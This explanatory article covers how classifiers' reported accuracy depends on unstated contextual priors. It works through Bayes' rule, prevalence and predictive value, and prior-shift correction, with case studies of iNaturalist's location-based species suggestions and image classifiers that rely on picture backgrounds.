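# Hidden contextual priors: AI systems whose accuracy depends on unstated assumptions about where they are used

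## What a contextual prior is and how it enters an accuracy figure

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as photographs into species or brain scans into "bleeding" and "no bleeding". It works from evidence about each case, such as the pixels of the scan. The place, the season, the hospital and the routine that brought the case to the program also carry information, because they make some answers more likely than others before anyone looks at the image. Such facts about the setting, which are not what the classifier is supposed to recognise, make up the *context*. The *contextual prior* is how likely each answer is given the context alone.

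Much of a classifier's accuracy can come from its contextual prior, and this is often fine. It becomes a problem when developers report the accuracy without stating the setting it depends on or measuring how much the setting contributes. The prior is then *hidden*, and someone using the classifier in a different setting cannot tell from the reported accuracy that it may not hold there.

### Bayes' rule with a context in it

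Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class to someone who knows both the evidence and the context:

P(class | evidence, context) ∝ P(evidence | class, context) × P(class | context)

The bar means "given", and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the product on the right for each class by the sum of the products for all classes gives probabilities that add up to one. P(evidence | class, context) measures how well the evidence fits the class, and P(class | context) is the contextual prior.

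*Context-Adaptive Deep Neural Networks via Bridge-Mode Connectivity* (Drenkow, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car that reads road signs. Stop signs are common in a city but become less common relative to 70 mph signs on a highway. Suppose a blurred image fits "stop" twice as well as it fits "70 mph". In a city where stop signs are four times as common as 70 mph signs, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of "stop". On a highway where they are a tenth as common, the odds are 5 to 1 against it. Both conclusions are sound, even though the image is the same. A sharp image would fit one sign so much better than the other that neither prior would matter much, so a contextual prior mainly affects the hard cases.

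An accuracy figure is an average over the contexts in the test set, each weighted by its share of the cases. If 90% of the test images come from cities, where the classifier gets 96% right, and 10% from highways, where it gets 60% right, the reported accuracy is 92.4%, but a driver who stays on highways gets 60%. Drenkow and colleagues point out that developers usually optimise for this average, which rewards good performance in ordinary conditions and leaves systems vulnerable to failure in rare ones.

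### One accuracy, two prevalences

Even within a single context, accuracy leaves out information that users need. Medicine has the clearest vocabulary for this information, and *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines the terms. Sensitivity is the probability that a person with the disease tests positive. Specificity is the probability that a person without it tests negative. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease. Prevalence is the share of the population that has the disease.

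Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it to 1,000 people.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV | Accuracy | Accuracy of answering "no" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 90% | 80% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 90% | 98% |

The accuracy stays the same, but a positive result goes from probably right to probably wrong. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, here 9. This factor is the same in both populations, but the starting odds differ, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49.

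The last column of the table shows how accurate a program can be using the prior alone, with no evidence. At 2% prevalence, a program that answers "no" for everybody is eight percentage points more accurate than the test, though it finds no one who is ill. This is why Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

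Working AI systems show the same swing. *AETHER*, a 2026 paper, describes a smartphone system that detects a failing blood supply by filming tissue that surgeons have moved to another part of the body. In the study, 24% of patients had this complication and the PPV was 0.71. At a more realistic prevalence of 5%, the projected PPV is about 0.29. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, puts the PPV of AI that looks for bleeding inside the skull at roughly 50 to 61% among unselected emergency patients, so nearly half of the alerts are false. Prevalence can also reverse a ranking. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* (2026) reports results for a detector of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, on several collections of recordings. On one collection, it caught only 58.3% of cases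 but had 99.3% specificity. At a prevalence of 2%, those results give a PPV of 0.63, compared with 0.53 for its results on another collection, where it caught far more cases.

All of these projections hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence varies. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* (2026) calls this a fundamental assumption of the method, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) treats the two quantities as stable for practical purposes. Usher-Smith and colleagues argue that the assumption rarely holds. Most diseases come in degrees, tests err most on people close to the diagnostic threshold, and the share of such people differs between populations. Doctors call the resulting variation in sensitivity and specificity the spectrum effect.

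Their invented example separates this effect from prevalence. A family doctor reads two studies of one test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other, in the general population, found 72% and 92%. The doctor applies both sets of figures to patients of whom 10% are infected, and gets a PPV of 78% from the hospital study and 50% from the other. Both calculations use the same prevalence, so the whole gap comes from who took part in the studies. The size of the effect varies among real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity, with specificity falling by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each added point of prevalence.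 At the top of that range, the test in the table would have 99% specificity at 2% prevalence, and if its sensitivity held, its PPV would be 65% instead of 16%. Adjusting for prevalence is therefore a first correction and does not replace measuring the test in the population that will use it.

### Scores, AUROC and calibration

Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a threshold above which the answer counts as "yes". Researchers often summarise these scores with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because each comparison is between one positive and one negative, AUROC does not depend on how common positives are. It is therefore steadier than accuracy when only prevalence changes,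 but it also cannot show that the PPV has collapsed.

A contextual prior can inflate AUROC if the test set pools several contexts. For example, a test set might combine two clinics with 1,000 patients each, where 30% of patients have the disease at the first clinic and 3% at the second. A program that gives every patient at the first clinic a high score and every patient at the second a low one, using no other information about them, would have an AUROC of 0.74.

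Calibration, a different property, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the cases that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, 80% turn out positive. AUROC ignores calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, and Flores and colleagues show that it amounts to grading an ideally calibrated version of the classifier instead of the real one. But even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be useless. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but that forecast is only a contextual prior and doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. It also stays calibrated only as long as the climate doesn't change. Any classifier's calibration is likewise specific to some population.

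### Re-weighting a classifier for a new setting

If the class frequencies have changed and nothing else has, a simple formula repairs the scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Write P for probabilities in the training data and P′ for those in the new setting:

P′(class | evidence) ∝ P(class | evidence) × P′(class) / P(class)

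One multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new prior to its old prior, then divides each result by the sum of these products over all classes. This replaces the training frequencies in the score with the current ones.

Suppose developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, a common design. It gives a patient a score of 0.9 for disease, but the prevalence in the clinic is 2%. The weight for "disease" is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the weight for "healthy" is 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Multiplying the scores of 0.9 and 0.1 by these weights gives 0.036 and 0.196, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.036/0.232, about 16%. This equals the PPV in the lower row of the table because a score of 0.9 from balanced training means the evidence favors disease nine to one, as a positive result in the table does.

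The correction is exact under three conditions. Each class must look the same as it did in training, meaning that P(evidence | class) has not changed. The scores must be true probabilities in the training setting. The user must know the new class frequencies or estimate them, which is possible even from cases without known answers. The correction cannot account for a class that never occurred in training, because its old prior is zero.

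Saerens and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with two equally common classes in training. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the uncorrected network got 90.1% right and the corrected one 94.0%. When the classes stayed balanced, the correction made no difference. Modern networks meet the condition on scores less well. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, note that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, tend to be over-confident, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls for calibrating the scores before re-weighting them. Across 30 medical image tasks, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that a change in prevalence, if left uncorrected, upset calibration, made the old decision threshold a poor choice and left the reported performance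 unrepresentative.

### How a prior gets into a system

Designers can build a prior into a system openly. Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, describes a robot that detects whether it is indoors or outdoors and re-weights its object classifier to match. Daba, McIntosh and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment*, tested networks trained on many kinds of object in simulated settings where only a few kinds occur. In one setting with three classes, weighting the scores by the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. The network and the photographs were the same, so the whole gain came from knowing the setting. A wrong prior, however, can reduce accuracy. With another network, in two of twelve settings, weighting by frequencies estimated from the network's own answers gave worse results than no correction, although the true frequencies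 would have helped.

A prior can also enter through training, without any decision by the designers. Training adjusts a network to use whatever predicts the answer in its training data, and the context often does. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the field's standard account of this. It defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned the positions.

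At least three rules fit those pictures, because a network could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar pictures can distinguish these rules, a problem researchers call underspecification. Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons why a network ends up with the unintended rule. That rule may be easier to learn, and once a simple predictor works, the usual training objective does little to favor a different one. Architecture also matters. A convolutional network would not have learned the position rule, because its design makes it largely insensitive to where a shape is. More data does not reliably help, since a large collection usually contains the same regularities as a small one, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

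Shortcuts and contextual priors overlap, but they are not the same. A network that recognises cats by the texture of their fur uses a shortcut unrelated to context, because the fur is part of the cat. A contextual prior need not be a shortcut if designers include it openly and users can update it.

The process that produced the data can introduce a prior even when the classifier itself does not. In the study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the designers fixed the prevalence at 50%, and every score reflects that choice. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment records cover only people its previous model accepted. Sometimes nobody can identify what the process built into the data. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets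 of two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. The accuracy of about a hundred existing models fell by between 3% and 15%, with no obvious change in what the pictures showed.

### What can change between test and use

A prior that was right for the test set can be wrong in a different setting. Statisticians classify such shifts by which part of the relation between evidence and answer changes. The terms for these shifts had been used inconsistently, so Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed the following definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

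| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift (prior shift) | How common each class is | How each class looks | An outbreak makes one disease more common; its symptoms are as before |
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | What a given input implies | Customers shop abroad more; a given pattern of purchases means fraud as often as before |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and answer | How often each input occurs | A pattern of purchases that used to be innocent comes to mean fraud |

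The direction of cause matters here. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve label shift for problems where the class produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms, and covariate shift for problems where the evidence determines the class, as a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. The re-weighting formula belongs to label shift alone. (Groh's own list of definitions holds P(class | evidence) fixed under label shift. That is a slip; the fixed quantity is P(evidence | class).)

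A real shift may fit more than one row of the table. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combined shifts were rarer than the pure forms, and considered them impossible to solve. Groh holds that most real shifts are mixed. The spectrum effect lends Groh some support, at least in medicine. A population with less disease also tends to have milder disease, so the class frequencies and how the classes look change together.

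Groh's larger complaint is that all three definitions describe how two sets of data differ but not why. Groh proposes the term *context shift* for a meaningful change in how people create, collect and curate the data, and suggests asking whom a task is for, when and where it takes place, how it is measured, and whether any intervention might alter the evidence or the answers. The term also covers deliberate tampering with inputs, but the narrower sense that matters for contextual priors is a change in the setting that makes the prior wrong. Context shift is harder to quantify than label shift, as Groh concedes, but it directs attention to things a hospital or company can find out by asking its own staff.

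### When a prior is hidden, and when it fails silently

Context is still worth using, because a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes in the setting it was built for. Bayes' rule requires the prior, and a doctor who interprets the same cough differently during an outbreak is reasoning correctly. Sipka and colleagues raised accuracy on a plant identification task by 3.4% by adapting to the class frequencies of the test set.

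The doctor, however, knows about the outbreak and can change the estimate when it ends. Users can't adjust for a prior that is hidden from them. They see 92% accuracy or an AUROC of 0.9 and attribute all of it to the program, when part of it comes from the place where the program was tested. They could see the prior if the figure came with both a description of the setting and the score that a predictor would get from the context without the evidence.

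If the setting then changes, the likely result is a *silent failure*, a loss of accuracy with no error message, drop in confidence or other signal to the user. The program's confidence is of little help in detecting the failure, because the program computes it with the same prior that is now wrong. Davis cites a news report that a target-recognition program evaluated by the US Air Force was right about 25% of the time, with a stated confidence of 90%.

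## Species identification apps that use the user's location

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi and help one another name them. When someone uploads a photo, the software suggests species, and it draws on two models to do so. One takes only the picture as input. The other, called the Geomodel, takes only the location.

The contextual prior in these apps is deliberate. iNaturalist describes it publicly, shows it as a map for each species and has measured how much accuracy it adds, so it is about as visible as such a prior can be. It still leads to confident mistakes, and some people use the app for years without knowing how location narrows the species it suggests.

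### From a location to a list of suggestions

Some species look so alike that a photo cannot settle which one it shows. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, give the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which tend to live in different parts of Europe. They trained a separate model of place and date, and multiplied its output by that of an ordinary image classifier:

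P(species | photo, place) ∝ P(species | photo) × P(species | place)

This follows from Bayes' rule under two assumptions. The first is that, once the species is known, the photo carries no further information about the location. Mac Aodha and colleagues concede that this is not quite true, because the background can reveal the location. The second is that all species are equally common overall. If they are not, one has to divide by P(species), as in the re-weighting formula.

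The location model learns from records of where people saw a species, and people hardly ever report where they looked and failed to find it. Mac Aodha and colleagues therefore treat a species as absent wherever nobody has recorded it. They call this a very strong assumption, but keep it because it lets the prior aggressively suppress wrong answers from the image classifier. They also model the photographers, because if someone who often photographs similar species visits a place and does not report this one, that is weak evidence that it isn't there.

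*Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (Cole, Van Horn and colleagues, 2023) used 35.5 million iNaturalist observations of 47,375 species to train a network, called SINR, that scores each species at a given location. In the fullest version of the method, each observation raises the observed species' score at that location, and lowers the scores of all other species there and of every species at a random location elsewhere. Most of these assumed absences are correct, because nearly all of the 47,375 species are missing from any one place. But training also lowers the score of a species that has just arrived somewhere and has not yet been recorded there.

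iNaturalist introduced its Geomodel, developed with the same research group, in September 2023. A suggestion now comes about as follows.

1. The image model scores species by how well they match the photo.
2. The Geomodel takes the location and gives each species a value, roughly the relative probability that it occurs there.
3. The software weights the image scores by these values and sorts the list.
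4. Species whose value passes a cut-off get the label "Expected Nearby", and by default the user sees only those.

If no lookalike passes the cut-off, the app shows lookalikes from anywhere, according to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* (2024). The default of removing species not found nearby is older than the Geomodel. An earlier release note, iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model*, reports that this eased a trade-off between global and regional accuracy.

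An app can use the same location prior to weight species or to filter them. With weighting, a very clear photo can still overcome a low prior. Filtering removes any species below the cut-off from the default list, however clear the photo is, as if the species had a prior of zero.

Before the Geomodel, iNaturalist counted observations in squares one degree wide and labelled a species "Seen Nearby" if anyone had recorded it in the square or its neighbours. The label is now "Expected" because it is based on a prediction. The Geomodel is trained on iNaturalist's own observations and an elevation map, so its predictions are closer to what users photograph in a place than to what lives there. In 2023 the training data included garden plants, and the model marked the king protea, a South African shrub, as expected in California. iNaturalist defended this by saying that people also want names for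 garden plants. The model also did not account for the time of year, and one user pointed out that it marked migratory species as expected three or four months before they were due.

### What location adds to the score

In the 2023 evaluation, the image model's first suggestion was right 75% of the time. Weighting by the one-degree grid raised this to 83%, and weighting by the Geomodel raised it to 87%, 12 percentage points above the image model alone. iNaturalist published the scores with and without location, but not the score for guessing from location alone. The filter kept the right answer in 94 of 100 cases, the same as the old grid. In the other six, a user who stuck to the default list could not have picked the right species.

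Those figures are out of date. *New Computer Vision Model (v2.12) with 1,983 new taxa* (Loarie, 2024) reported an average of 89.1% for iNaturalist in April 2024, and *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* (Loarie, 2024) reported 90.7% that October. More recent results have come as charts. A participant in the iNaturalist forum thread *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so* read the November 2025 chart as showing 78% to 90% for birds.

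Accuracy varies widely around this average. In April 2024, it was above 90% in Europe and North America and as low as the 60s in Africa. A visitor to an African game reserve who relies on the 89% figure is in the same position as the highway driver in the previous section. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* (2024) attributes the gap to the data, because the models learn more about places where more people take pictures. The same post reports that using location improves accuracy by as much as 20% for some groups.

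A subtler problem with the test is that the people who supply its labels also use location. iNaturalist scores its models against "Research Grade" observations, those where the community has agreed on a species. *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct* (Loarie, 2024) suggests that these labels are fairly reliable. But one commenter on the Geomodel's launch doubted that anybody could separate California's three tree frogs by appearance, and noted that nearly all the identifications nevertheless matched a well-known range map. Labels for such frogs rely on a contextual prior themselves, so a classifier that uses location gets credit for agreeing with them. Another commenter noted in 2024 that if users take their identifications from the app's suggestions, comparing the app with its users is not an independent test. It is unknown how many of the 12 points come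 from this kind of agreement, though it would be surprising if none did.

### A newcomer that looks like a resident

Suppose a photo fits species A twenty times as well as species B, but people nearby have recorded B 999 times for every record of A. Using the photo alone, with no prior preference for either species, an app would give A a probability of about 95%. Adding the local records makes the odds of A against B 20 to 999, which lowers A's probability to 20/1,019, or about 2%.

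The 98% figure is correct as long as the records reflect what lives nearby. About 980 of a thousand such photos show B, and an app that ignored location would misidentify all of those.

If A spreads until it is as common as B, but the records don't yet show it, 20 in 21 photos like this one will show A. The system will still answer B with 98% confidence, and will be correct about 5% of the time.

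| How strongly the photo favours A | Probability given to A | Probability given to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20 to 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 999 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20,000 to 1 | 95% | 5% |

For a species new to the area, results improve from the first row to the last, but users can't tell from the app's confidence which row applies. Confidence is highest when the photo shows least and the wrong answer rests almost entirely on old records. It drops noticeably only when the photo is nearly strong enough to overturn the prior, so a user who double-checks only low-confidence answers will check few of the misidentified newcomers.

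In this example, A overtakes B once it makes up more than one in 21 of the pair's local records, but users have to enter those records against the app's advice. Every beginner who accepts the first suggestion records another A as B, unless a more experienced user notices and corrects it. The default filter can make this worse by removing A from the list. The fallback to lookalikes from anywhere doesn't help either, because B is a lookalike that is expected locally.

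### How often the odd record is right

iNaturalist has checked what happens when a record and the Geomodel disagree. It ranked 2.1 million dragonfly observations by how unusual their locations were, and sent the most unusual 0.01%, which came to 223 records, to the dragonfly expert Dennis Paulson. As iNaturalist reports, 197 of them (88%) carried the wrong name. The other 26 were legitimate, among them a slaty skimmer in Colorado that extended the known range of its species. Some of the 26 were unusual only to the model. A highland meadowhawk from Haiti, for instance, did not surprise Paulson. In a similar check of 500,000 hoverfly observations, 267 of the 365 most unusual (73%) turned out to be misidentifications.

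A location prior counts most heavily against records of species outside their known range. Those records are usually misidentifications, which is a good argument for using location by default. Most people who think they have found a tropical dragonfly in a temperate garden have found something else, and an app that encouraged them would add many errors to the database.

The exceptions matter more than their number suggests, though. A range extension or the first record of an invasive species is far more valuable to a biologist than another correct record of a common one. The dragonfly check also missed the most important failures, because it started from records already labeled as out-of-place species. If the app and its users mistook a newcomer for a local species, the record is stored under the local name and its location looks ordinary. The 26 exceptions therefore include only newcomers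 that were recorded under their own names.

The same prior can also help people find unusual records. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* (2024) introduced a tool that ranks each species' observations by how unexpected they are under the Geomodel, so that volunteers can check the most unusual first. Its main example is the Joro spider, an Asian species spreading through the southeastern United States, with outlying records in Oklahoma and Boston. Most of the records the tool highlighted at first were errors. One user reviewed the 20 most unusual records in Alaska and judged 18 to be likely mistakes and two to be possible discoveries. iNaturalist hopes the tool will become an early-warning system for invasive species, but the Geomodel can continue to mark a species as unexpected after it has become established. It did so for Italian cave salamanders in Germany,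 where a well-documented introduced population had more than 60 observations.

No published figure appears to exist for how accurate the suggestions are on out-of-range or invasive species. iNaturalist breaks its results down by continent and type of organism, and errors on these species would barely change the overall average. If one test photo in 200 showed such a species and the app misnamed every one, the average would fall by half a point, while iNaturalist treats differences of up to about two points between releases as noise. Benchmarks for range models can also exclude these cases on purpose. *SAGE* (2026) has an option to score a model only at places inside each species' native range, which leaves out introduced populations.

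### Residents that the filter leaves out

The filter can exclude common species as well as new ones. In 2024 a user in southwestern British Columbia reported, in *CV Has Stopped Recognizing Eastern Grey Squirrels In Introduced Range*, that the app no longer suggested the eastern grey squirrel, an introduced species and by far the most commonly observed squirrel there. The grey squirrel was the top suggestion with the filter off, but when it was on, the app suggested native squirrels that clearly did not match. The location was just outside the species' expected range, and a reply in the thread explained that iNaturalist had to set the boundary somewhere.

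Complaints of this kind continued in 2026. In *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, Keir describes a case from Sequoia National Park in California. Users have recorded the shrub *Malacothamnus fremontii* there many times but have never recorded its relative *M. orbiculatus*. The app suggested *M. orbiculatus* and left out *M. fremontii*. When Keir switched the filter off, *M. fremontii* came second among the species suggestions.

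Another user in the thread traced this to the hexagons into which the Geomodel divides the world, which covered about 1,800 square kilometres each in 2023. According to this user, the model learns a single elevation for each hexagon, taken at the centre. The centre of this hexagon is at about 3,000 metres, but people found the plant near the edge, at about 1,000. Because the model has learned that the plant grows at low elevations, it rules out the whole hexagon, including the part where the plant grows. Similarly, the largest park in one coastal city shares a hexagon with the mountains to the north, and a user who knows the park well says the app often misses its grey squirrels, which number in the thousands.

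Keir proposed marking a species as expected in any hexagon where people have recorded it several times. The objection in the thread was that this would create new wrong suggestions. A lowland bird recorded at one corner of a hexagon would be suggested on the mountain in the middle, perhaps ranked above the correct highland species. Without published figures, nobody can say whether such errors would be more common than those caused by leaving species out. Supporters answered that leaving a species out does more harm, because nearly everyone who photographs it there gets a wrong suggestion, whereas an extra species does harm only if it resembles the right one and the user picks it. One supporter pointed out that the Geomodel lists the Eurasian eagle-owl as expected in large parts of the United States, and said they had never seen anyone in the counties they follow choose it by mistake.

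The supporters have the better of this, I think most readers would agree, for species with a good number of verified records.

 It would do nothing for a first arrival, which has no records to count.

A model that maps species' ranges better does not always make a better prior for identifying photos, as iNaturalist found in 2025. With version 2.22, it switched the Geomodel to SINR, which learns from individual observations instead of hexagons. In the announcement, which a user quotes in the thread *CV suggestions have gotten much, much worse at San Jacinto Mountain*, iNaturalist said SINR was better at mapping ranges but expected it to need more work before it helped identify photos as well as the previous model. Users soon noticed errors. On San Jacinto Mountain in California, the system identified two common red-flowered gooseberries as a yellow-flowered one that does not grow there. iNaturalist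 returned to the hexagons with version 2.24, according to a staff message quoted in *CV suggesting taxa not known from the region with confidence*. A staff member then found the maps better overall, though the observation that had prompted the complaint was again just outside the expected range.

All of this is documented, and a user can switch the filter off, but in practice the prior is hidden from beginners. Even a participant in *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking* who had used iNaturalist for several years learned of the option only by asking on the forum why the suggestions had become so poor. The same person asked why an average user would ever choose to see species "not expected nearby". Keir adds that a list with only one plausible species makes beginners feel certain.

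### Birdsong, bats and softer filters

BirdNET and Merlin, which identify birds by their calls, can also use location, as can SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for photos from automatic wildlife cameras. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) reports that a strict location filter deleted 517 detections of nine species at a zoo in Abu Dhabi, almost a third of the raw detections, and left 1,146. The deleted detections included 42 of the great spotted woodpecker, a woodland bird with no plausible wild presence in Abu Dhabi in July. At Chirundu, the study's African savanna site, the filter deleted nothing. Such a filter is poorly suited to a zoo because it is based on where birds live in the wild. A few improbable species, such as the Eurasian wigeon, still passed the filter in Abu Dhabi, and these detections may be errors or captive birds.

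Location can help identify bat species that a sound classifier cannot. *ChiroEcho* (2026) describes a test in which researchers left two species of pipistrelle out of the training data, so the classifier could not name them. The classifier identified the genus from the call, and the researchers used the location to choose the species. This gave the right species for 69.5% of recordings of one and 95.4% of the other. Because the choice of species depends entirely on the location prior, the call could not correct a wrong choice if a second pipistrelle species moved into the area.

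It is unclear whether Seek, iNaturalist's simpler app for identifying species through the phone's camera, uses location. In 2023 iNaturalist wrote that the Geomodel was small enough to run on a phone and might one day inform Seek's suggestions. In 2024 a user complained that Seek still ignored location and suggested species from the wrong part of the world. iNaturalist gave Seek a newer image model early in 2026 and listed only minor bug fixes for the app in its July 2026 update, but its notices about these changes don't resolve the question. If Seek doesn't use location, it will mistake common local species for exotic ones more often than an app that does, but location won't count against a species that is new to an area.

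A location filter can also be less strict than iNaturalist's. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a system for identifying the plants in photographs of survey plots. A species with at least 40 records within 250 kilometres gets no geographical penalty. If a species has no records in that radius, the system multiplies its score by a small fixed factor. It applies a similar penalty to species that usually grow at a very different altitude. No score drops to zero, so an unexpected plant can still rank first if the photo is clear enough. A rule like this would have kept the grey squirrel in British Columbia as a possible identification.

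## Image recognition that depends on the background of the picture

iNaturalist keeps its location prior in a separate model, and a user who distrusts the filter can switch it off. An image classifier can pick up a similar prior without anyone putting it there. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network comes to treat grass as evidence for a cow. Nobody can switch that off, because the grass and the cow reach the network as pixels of the same picture.

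### Why training on whole pictures rewards the background

During training, a network usually gets each photograph with a single label, such as "cow". Nothing marks which pixels show the cow, so the network can learn to use the background as a shortcut, just as the small network trained by Geirhos and colleagues learned to use the positions of the stars and moons.

Suppose a training set has as many cows as camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 10% on sand, and the camels the other way round. Judging by the background alone, an animal on sand is then nine times as likely to be a camel as a cow. A network that uses this pattern will get more of the blurred and half-hidden animals right, both in training and on test pictures from the same source. But it will label a cow on a beach correctly only if the animal's appearance favors "cow" over "camel" by more than nine to one.

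Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed this dependence in Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, "cow" was not among its top five labels, which included "water", "beach" and "seashore", all with a confidence of at least 0.97.

### The same animals in front of new cameras

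To measure the effect, Beery and colleagues used images from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The dataset had 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. The researchers trained models on images that ten of the cameras took on even days. They then tested the models on images from the same cameras on odd days, and on images of the same species from nine other cameras in the region.

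| What the classifier received | Error at known cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, using the most confident image of each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Most developers would have measured only the accuracy in the first column, because the standard method is to test on held-out images from the same source. They would have reported 81% accuracy for whole images, but a biologist who set up a new camera would have got 59%.

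More training images from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at new cameras. Using all of the images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on pictures cropped to the animal from 80.6% to 83.4%.

The background's share of the gap is harder to measure, because a new camera also brings different lighting, angles and distances. Cropping removes most of the scenery and cuts the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but it also makes the animal larger in the picture, which helps at known cameras too. Each camera also records its own mix of species, so a network that recognises a particular rock or fence can use it much as iNaturalist uses a location. Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras and concluded that it probably did not explain the loss. That rules out a general change in prevalence, but the network may still have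 gained some accuracy at known cameras by learning which animals appear at each one.

Detecting animals transferred to new cameras better than identifying their species. Given a whole burst of images, a detector, which draws a box around each animal, did almost as well at new cameras as at known ones. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) therefore proposed running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local images. It warned that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, where both the species and the backgrounds change. The iWildCam contests, which grew out of this work, took up that harder problem. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tests models on a new region with a partly different set of species.

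Cropping has since become normal practice, and *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) follows it. But the best systems still use the background. *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels* (2026) describes the winning entry in the 2021 contest, which gave the crop 70% of the weight and the whole image 30%. Whole images work better than crops for herds, where the rest of the picture contains more of the same animal.

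### Swapping the background

Editing the pictures gives a cleaner experiment than moving the camera. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted pictures from the ImageNet collection into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, after two kinds of training. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

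| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which lower accuracy whatever the background. The second and third rows both include this loss, so the difference between them, 6 points for one network and 14 for the other, is due to the mismatch. Across all the networks tested, this difference ranged from 6 to 22 points.

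Both networks score 96% on the original pictures, so comparing their accuracy would not show that one depends on the background more than twice as much as the other. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this difference. Training on more pictures of the nine classes left it almost unchanged, and training on finer classes narrowed it only slightly.

The study's most quoted result is that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds for each object, and does not measure how often a typical change of scene fools the network. On the original pictures, the background rarely misled the network, and the network needed it to classify about 35% of them correctly. This large benefit explains why training preserves the network's reliance on backgrounds.

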